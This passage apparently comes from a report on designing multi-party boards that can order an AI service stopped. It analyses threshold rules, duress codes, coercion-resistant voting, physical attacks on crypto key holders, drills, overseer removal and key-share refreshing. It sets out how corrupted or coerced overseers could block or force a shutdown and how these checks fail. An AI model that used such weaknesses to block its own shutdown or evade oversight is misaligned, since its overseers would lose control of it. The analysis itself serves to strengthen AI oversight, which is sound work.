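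An overseer under orders to stay silent has no reason to enter a password. Regular check-ins or a renewal rule would give the overseer a reason to do so.

A duress signal must also have some effect on the count. If it stopped the system immediately, an attacker who wanted a stop would only have to threaten one overseer, whatever the threshold. Discarding the coerced order and alerting the other overseers avoids this:

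- Under the any-one rule, the service keeps running and any of the other four can still stop it.
- Under a majority rule, the other four can still supply the three orders needed.
- Under unanimity, discarding one vote blocks every stop until that overseer is free or someone replaces them.

Under unanimity, it might be better to count a duress signal as a stop order, since four other overseers would still have to sign. But an attacker who wanted a stop could then use threats to collect orders one at a time, as they could without duress codes.

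Overseers could be given a special code that means "someone is forcing me to stay silent." If this code counted as a stop order, an attacker who wanted to stop the system could order overseers to stay silent and expect them to send the code. Such a threat may be a sign that someone has something to hide, but it does not prove that the system is dangerous. A threatened overseer who believes the system is dangerous needs a way to send an ordinary stop order without the attacker seeing it.

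Discarding a coerced vote has the opposite effect under a renewal rule. If all five overseers must permit the system to run, discarding one coerced permission halts it. An attacker who wanted to stop the system could threaten an overseer into giving permission, expecting the overseer to use the duress code and so void that permission.

### Voting without the coercer knowing

Juels and colleagues designed an election scheme that lets a voter deceive a coercer. Each voter receives a secret credential at registration. A voter under threat can hand over a fake credential, which the coercer cannot distinguish from the real one, and later vote with the real one over an anonymous channel. The authorities compare encrypted credentials with an encrypted list of genuine ones, so they can discard votes cast with fake credentials without learning who cast which ballot. A coercer who orders someone to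 abstain cannot tell whether that person voted.

The scheme requires a registration process that the coercer cannot observe or corrupt. It also assumes that the coercer does not watch the voter continuously, though kidnappers might well do so.

On a board of five, the main difficulty is that the result itself can reveal who disobeyed a coercer. Juels and colleagues give the example of a coercer who orders one voter to abstain and knows that the other hundred will vote. If the total is 101, the coercer knows that the victim voted. No election scheme can prevent this, because protection depends on the coercer's uncertainty about what everyone else will do.

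The stop threshold affects how easily an attacker can tell whether a threatened overseer obeyed. Suppose the attacker orders an overseer to stay silent and can see only whether the service stops. Under unanimity, a stop proves that the victim disobeyed. Under the any-one rule, any of the other four could have caused it, so the victim can deny having signed. If the attacker instead orders the overseer to sign and the service keeps running, the victim must have disobeyed under the any-one rule, but under unanimity someone else may have refused. A majority rule gives some cover in both cases, unless the attacker knows how the others will vote. A duress code that discards a coerced order gives the same cover, and also fails if the result exposes the victim.

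### Attacks on cryptocurrency owners

Violence against people who hold cryptocurrency keys is the closest evidence on how physical threats might work against overseers. In what the industry calls a wrench attack, criminals confront the owner in person and demand an immediate transfer. Fortune reported that kidnappers severed a cofounder's finger in one case from early 2025.

Such attacks have become more common. Jameson Lopp, who has logged them for about a decade, counted roughly 70 in 2025, the most in any year (The Block, *'A record year for wrench attacks'*, 2026). The security company CertiK (2026) verified 52 in the first half of 2026, up from 39 in the first half of 2025. All the increase came in the first quarter; the second-quarter total was 17 in both years. Home invasions rose from one to 20 and kidnappings from 12 to 16.

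The true numbers are probably higher. CertiK verified 33 attacks in France in the first half of 2026, while the French interior minister reported 77 incidents there. In the 2025 talk *Bitcoin 2025 Wrench Attacks*, Lopp said some victims stay silent because publicity might attract another attack, and that criminals have attacked some people more than once.

Estimates of the money involved differ widely. The analysis firm Chainalysis put the amount stolen by mid-2026 at $30 million, according to Muncaster's *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses* (2026). When Chainalysis also counted failed attempts, ransom demands and money later recovered, its totals were $316 million for 2024, $180 million for 2025 and $107 million for 2026 so far, according to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026). CertiK, which also includes demands and recovered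 money, recorded a rise from $10.5 million in the first half of 2025 to $124.2 million in the first half of 2026. The number of attacks is therefore better evidence of a growing threat than the sums.

None of these counts shows whether sharing keys protected the victims. CertiK recommends requiring several signers in different places, because criminals can force a person who controls all the money to transfer it. That makes sense, but CertiK sells security services and does not compare what happened to owners with and without shared keys. Such a comparison would also need to include attacks that criminals abandoned or never attempted because they knew one person could not move the money.

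When keys are shared, criminals can also hold one person hostage and make demands of the rest. In April 2026 kidnappers in Malaysia held a South Korean man for four days and demanded 10 million USDT, a cryptocurrency worth about a dollar a unit. His family paid 3 million, and the authorities later recovered most of it. An attacker could similarly hold one overseer and demand stop orders from the other four. CertiK notes that criminals often threaten relatives, employees or close friends because these people are easier to reach than the owner.

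The comparison with AI overseers is limited here in the same ways as it was for the shared-key thefts. The criminals want key holders to sign, not to withhold their signatures, and *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) points out that nobody can reverse a coerced transfer.

### Hidden and scattered overseers

Keeping overseers in different cities forces an attacker who needs several signatures to threaten several people in different places at about the same time. It offers little protection where one vote is enough, because more locations give the attacker more chances to find a poorly guarded overseer.

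CertiK also recommends delaying large transfers so that a victim cannot hand over everything at once. Overseers could similarly delay restarting a system, which would give them time to discover a coerced approval. Delaying every stop would be much riskier, because a dangerous system would keep running in the meantime.

Overseers are harder to threaten or bribe if their identities are secret. An institution such as the regulator cannot be anonymous, but it could keep secret which employee holds its key. Such secrets can leak. CertiK reports that French authorities accused a tax employee of selling confidential information about cryptocurrency investors to criminals, and that attackers combine leaked records with social media to find a target's home and family.

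Hiding key holders' identities may keep criminals from finding them, but it also makes a corrupted overseer harder to notice. If nobody outside the board knows who holds the evaluator's key, a journalist cannot discover that the developer is paying that person. Someone trustworthy would have to know the holders' names and check their finances, but a criminal who bribed that person could learn every name.

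## Whether a corrupted overseer can be found and replaced in time

A five-member board that decides by majority can withstand two corrupted overseers at a time, but the board may serve for years. Suppose each honest overseer has a 2% chance of becoming corrupt each year, independently of the others, and nobody ever finds out. After one year, the chance that at least three are corrupt is 0.008%. After ten years, each overseer has an 18.3% chance of being corrupt, and the chance that at least three are corrupt is 4.6%, nearly 600 times as high.

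Finding and replacing corrupted overseers keeps the number down. At 2% a year, an overseer stays honest for 50 years on average. If the board takes an average of *D* years to replace one who has become corrupt, each seat is corrupt for *D*/(50 + *D*) of the time:

| Average time to find and replace | Share of the time a seat is corrupt | Chance that at least three of five are corrupt |
|---|---|---|
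| 3 months | 0.5% | 0.0001% |
| 1 year | 2.0% | 0.007% |
| 5 years | 9.1% | 0.65% |
| Never, after ten years | 18.3% | 4.6% |

For short delays, the probability of a corrupt majority (last column) grows roughly with the cube of the delay. Cutting the average delay from a year to six months makes a corrupt majority nearly eight times less likely.

### Signed orders and missing votes

An investigator knows which keys to examine on the day of a forced stop, because it leaves signed, dated orders. A blocked stop is harder to detect because it leaves only missing votes, which may go unnoticed until the harm becomes visible, perhaps months later.

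Networks of machines have the same problem. If a machine signs two contradictory votes, its signatures prove that it misbehaved, but a machine that withholds its vote leaves no such proof. *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues, 2025) proves that investigators can reliably trace missing votes only if fewer than half the machines are corrupt and the network delivers messages on time more than half the time. Investigators can trace contradictory votes even if all but two machines are corrupt.

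Under a majority rule, it takes three of the five overseers to block a stop. If the board investigates itself, those three can also outvote the other two on whom to blame. Under a 4-of-5 rule, two overseers can block a stop, but the three honest ones still have a majority in the investigation.

An accusation that an overseer stayed silent is also hard to check. Suppose the evaluator says a warning never arrived and the safety office says it sent one. *Vigil* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that outsiders cannot tell a machine that ignores several others from several machines that falsely claim it ignored them. A trusted monitor avoids this difficulty. If every warning passes through the counting device, which collects a signed receipt from each overseer, the board can see which warnings each overseer received.

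A receipt still does not show that silence was corrupt. An honest machine has to vote in every round, but an honest overseer who thinks the service is safe sends nothing. Suppose again that each overseer has a 2% chance of being corrupt, and that honest ones raise false alarms 5% of the time and overlook dangers 20% of the time. If corrupt overseers always do what the attacker wants, the chance that one who stayed silent during a danger is corrupt is

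0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2) = 9.3%

Repeated errors are more revealing:

| Number of such errors in a row | Chance of corruption after silence during dangers | Chance of corruption after orders for needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 29% |
| 2 | 34% | 89% |
| 3 | 72% | 99% |

One bad vote of either kind is therefore weak grounds for expulsion. Two needless shutdown orders are strong evidence of corruption, but it takes four missed dangers to reach similar confidence, and the first might already be a catastrophe. The table also assumes that honest errors are independent, so an honest overseer who repeatedly misreads the same kind of evidence would look corrupt.

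The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) had to void its own election in November 2025 because decrypting the result required key parts from all three trustees, and one part was missing. IACR (2025) announced that a trustee had lost it through an honest mistake. The public record showed only that two trustees had uploaded their contributions and the third had not, and it would have looked the same if the third had refused to take part. One trustee resigned and the association named a replacement, but the new trustee could not supply the lost part, so members had to vote again. The association also decided to require only two of the three trustees in future, which lets it decrypt a result when one is missing but also allows two who collude to decrypt votes.

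### Written reasons, reviews and drills

An overseer's silence would be easier to investigate if every overseer had to answer each warning by a deadline with a signed "stop" or "no stop" and the reasons. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the Tendermint family of agreement protocols, describes a similar remedy for machines, in which every machine continually signs the records needed to trace a stall.

The signed decisions in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* include a written rationale that the signer cannot later deny giving. A corrupt overseer can still sign a plausible excuse, but a reviewer may be able to check parts of it. For example, the overseer may claim to have repeated a test that does not appear in the laboratory's logs. Reviewers should judge the excuse on the evidence available when it was signed. They should also examine warnings that did not lead to a stop, because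 otherwise they will miss every case in which a corrupt overseer blocked one. As discussed under bribery, a drawback of signed decisions is that they also let a briber see who obeyed.

Investigators can also look for evidence of corruption beyond how overseers vote. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI companies to rescreen staff every 18 months at the lowest level of access and every 13 months at the highest, and to suspend access when monitoring reveals signs of risk. If an overseer becomes corrupt at a random time, checks every 13 months take 6.5 months on average to find it, even if no check misses it. If each check catches only half of corrupt overseers, the average rises to 19.5 months.

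Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is inherently limited and that companies may need government help. Such help would be awkward for a board that includes a regulator or several rival states, because the government doing the vetting would gain influence over who sits on the board.

In an unannounced drill, the organizers send overseers a realistic false warning and see who signs a stop order. An honest overseer who overlooks 20% of dangers would fail three drills in a row only 0.8% of the time, so a blocker who ignored every warning would soon stand out.

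But a blocker who can recognize a drill will pass it and stay silent only when the danger is real. A developer that has bribed the evaluator may know when its own system has really malfunctioned, and can tell the evaluator which warning to ignore. A useful drill therefore has to fool anyone who might be bribing an overseer, as well as the overseers. Drills also reveal little about an overseer who would force an unwarranted stop, since signing is the right response to a drill. Catching that overseer would take a different exercise, using harmless evidence that an attacker might want to present as a danger.

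Drills also create a way to block a stop. The device has to ignore orders sent during a drill, so whoever labels the drills could label a real emergency as a drill, and five genuine orders would have no effect. The organizers could reduce this risk by giving the device a sealed list of drill times in advance, though an attacker who saw the list could time an attack for a drill.

Routine check-ins reveal less than drills. Base's *security council* and Optimism's *Safe Contract Extensions* describe check-ins for the emergency groups of two more Ethereum networks. Like the signals that Lido's committees send, these check-ins show only that members are active and still control their keys.

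### Voting to remove an overseer

Once the overseers suspect a colleague, they need a rule for removing that person. Removal is a second vote, with its own forcing and blocking. If all five can vote, including the accused, the numbers are these:

| Votes needed to expel | Corrupted overseers needed to expel an honest one | Corrupted overseers needed to protect a corrupted one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
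| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

If three votes are enough to remove an overseer, three corrupted overseers can expel the two honest ones. Under a majority rule, the three could already force or block any stop, but expelling the honest two makes their control harder to undo, because no honest member is left to warn outsiders. If removal takes four votes, those three cannot expel the honest two, but any two corrupted overseers can protect each other. Barring the accused from voting does not solve this, since the accused's partner can still withhold the fourth vote.

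Cheng and colleagues prove a general version of the first problem, showing that under any procedure a corrupt majority can produce enough accusations to convict any honest machine. They also show that a low threshold for conviction is dangerous even without a conspiracy. In their tests, 2% of messages went missing. Convicting a machine once its accusers outnumbered the faults the system was built to withstand would have convicted 91.2% of honest machines. Requiring accusations from a majority of all the machines cut that to 0.002%.

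Expelling an overseer also changes the tolerances of the stop rule. With five overseers and a threshold of three, the board withstands two corrupted overseers in each direction. If it expels one and keeps the threshold at three, *n* falls to 4:

- The tolerance against forcing is still *k* − 1 = 2.
- The tolerance against blocking falls to *n* − *k* = 1.

This makes a mistaken expulsion especially harmful. Suppose two overseers are corrupt and persuade one honest colleague to help them expel another honest overseer. Before the expulsion, the three honest overseers could order a stop. Afterward, only two honest overseers are left, and the corrupt pair can block every stop.

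Expelling a corrupted overseer helps more against forced stops than against blocked ones. Once expelled, an overseer can no longer issue false stop orders. But if the expelled overseer was withholding orders and the threshold stays at three, a stop still needs three orders from the same remaining members. To make a stop easier, the board has to fill the seat with someone honest or lower the threshold. With four members and a threshold of two, the board could withstand one corrupted overseer trying to force a stop, or two trying to block one.

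Some systems automatically adjust the number of votes required when members are removed. Lewellen, writing for the security company OpenZeppelin, describes an Optimism mechanism that removes inactive members while keeping the threshold at 75%. On a small board, rounding can make the rule stricter. If five overseers used a 75% threshold, rounded up, they would need four votes. After one removal, the remaining four would need three votes, and after another, the remaining three would all have to agree.

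Optimism's original design also set a minimum size for the group. If removals shrank the group below that minimum, every member lost access and a fallback owner took sole control (Optimism, 2026). Optimism considered that role suitable for other groups with stronger security. An attacker who had corrupted the fallback owner could gain control by making enough members unreachable, without corrupting any of them.

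### Removal by an outside body

A court, a legislature or the body that appoints the overseers could remove them instead. Two corrupted overseers could no longer protect each other from removal, and three could no longer expel the honest ones. But an attacker who captured the outside body could replace three overseers with allies and control every later vote, so the board would be no harder to capture than that body.

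The outside body could still block a shutdown even if it lost the power to appoint replacements. If it removed three of the five overseers and the threshold stayed at three, the remaining two could never order a stop. Limiting it to one removal a year would be safer, provided someone else filled the seat before the next removal.

Arbitrum, the network whose council froze part of the money stolen from Kelp DAO, lets either the council or token holders remove a council member. The council needs nine of its 12 members to expel a colleague, the same number that Tally, a site for votes by token holders, lists for emergency changes. Four corrupted members can therefore block each other's expulsion. According to *Security Council Members*, removal by token holders requires votes in favor from at least 10% of eligible tokens, and those votes must make up at least five-sixths of the votes cast.

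If exactly 10% of tokens vote for removal, opponents with just over 2% can defeat it, so a small holder could protect a corrupted member when turnout is low. The guide from the Arbitrum DAO, the network's governing body of token holders, instead requires only that 10% of tokens take part, so about 8.4% in favor could be enough. The guide defers to the network's constitution, but a member facing expulsion would have a strong incentive to exploit the ambiguity.

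### Rotating overseers and refreshing key shares

Fixed terms limit how long a corrupted overseer can serve, even if nobody notices the corruption. Suppose one of the five seats changes hands each year, newcomers arrive honest, and each overseer again has a 2% annual chance of becoming corrupt. Just before each change, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.16%, and it no longer rises from year to year. But newcomers know less about the system, and each appointment is a chance to install an ally.

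Overseers' keys can be replaced more often than the overseers themselves. *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) studies an attacker that moves through a network like a virus. The paper assumes that detection keeps pace with infection, so every machine may be infected at some point, but only a limited fraction at once. *Efficient Dynamic-Resharing "Verifiable Secret Sharing" Against Mobile Adversary* (Alon, Galil and Yung, 1995) applies the same idea to secrets divided among trustees.

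Suppose the overseers hold shares of one stop key instead of five separate keys. An example with three overseers, any two of whom can recover the key, shows how refreshing the shares works. Let the key be 7, which is the height of the line 7 + 2*x* at *x* = 0. Each overseer receives one of the heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 9, 11 and 13. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the key, while one point alone reveals nothing about the key.

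At the end of the month, the overseers add 3*x* to the line, which becomes 7 + 5*x*. Their shares become 12, 17 and 22, but the key is still 7. A thief who stole the first overseer's old share, 9, and now steals the second overseer's new share, 17, would draw the line 1 + 8*x* and get the wrong key, 1. To succeed, the thief must steal two shares within the same month. In real schemes, the numbers are very large, the participants choose the added line jointly so that nobody controls it, and everyone must erase their old shares.

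Refreshing the shares of a signing key can greatly reduce the risk of theft. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance each month of copying each of five shares, and three are enough to sign. Over five years without refreshing, the thief has a 41% chance of collecting three. With monthly refreshing, the thief must copy three in the same month, and the chance of that happening at any point in the five years is about 0.06%. Replacing five separate keys each month would give the same protection, but the new verification keys would have to be loaded onto the device. Refreshing shares leaves the key that verifies orders unchanged, so it suits chips on which that key can't be altered.

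Refreshing the shares does not remove a disloyal overseer. A bribed overseer takes part in the refresh, receives a valid new share and can misuse it the next day. A thief who still controls an overseer's computer can also copy the new share when it arrives. Rotating duties helps more against collusion. Thiergart and colleagues quote U.S. government guidance that recommends considering rotation where two people must approve an action.

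Key changes can also interfere with removal. Trail of Bits (2025) reviewed a change that lets Arbitrum's council members replace their own keys without a vote. It found that a member who had just changed keys could stay on the council if a removal order named the old key instead of the member.

### Revoking access during a dispute

Critch and Krueger advise making access revocable on suspicion. This would let a board act before it has proof, which matters if a thief is using a stolen key. But overseers could easily abuse this power, especially when they disagree about whether to stop the system.

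Suppose a stop requires orders from a majority of the five overseers. After a warning, the regulator and the evaluator sign stop orders, and the users' body is about to sign the third. The safety office and the data-center company are corrupted and want to keep the dangerous service running, so they claim that someone has stolen the evaluator's key. If two votes are enough to suspend an overseer, and suspension cancels the overseer's earlier order, these two can block the stop by suspending the evaluator, even though the majority rule was supposed to withstand two corrupted overseers. Emergency suspension therefore needs at least three votes, unless the suspended overseer's earlier order still counts.

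*Identity-Bound Governance* has a rule that would preserve such orders. The system records when it revokes a person's authority, still accepts what that person signed beforehand, and rejects anything signed later. The evaluator's order would stand, and the users' body could complete the stop. The device would have to record when each order arrived, because a thief could put a false date on one. But a thief's orders would also stand if they arrived before the revocation, so the board might have to reverse a needless stop.

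The board could instead forbid changes to its membership while considering a warning. But a corrupted overseer who expected to be expelled could then issue a warning to delay the expulsion vote. Limits on repeated pauses and a deadline for each incident would restrict this tactic.

A standby overseer could take the suspended member's place at once, keeping five votes and a threshold of three. The board would have to choose the standby before any dispute began, because accusers who could choose one during the dispute could replace an honest member with an ally.
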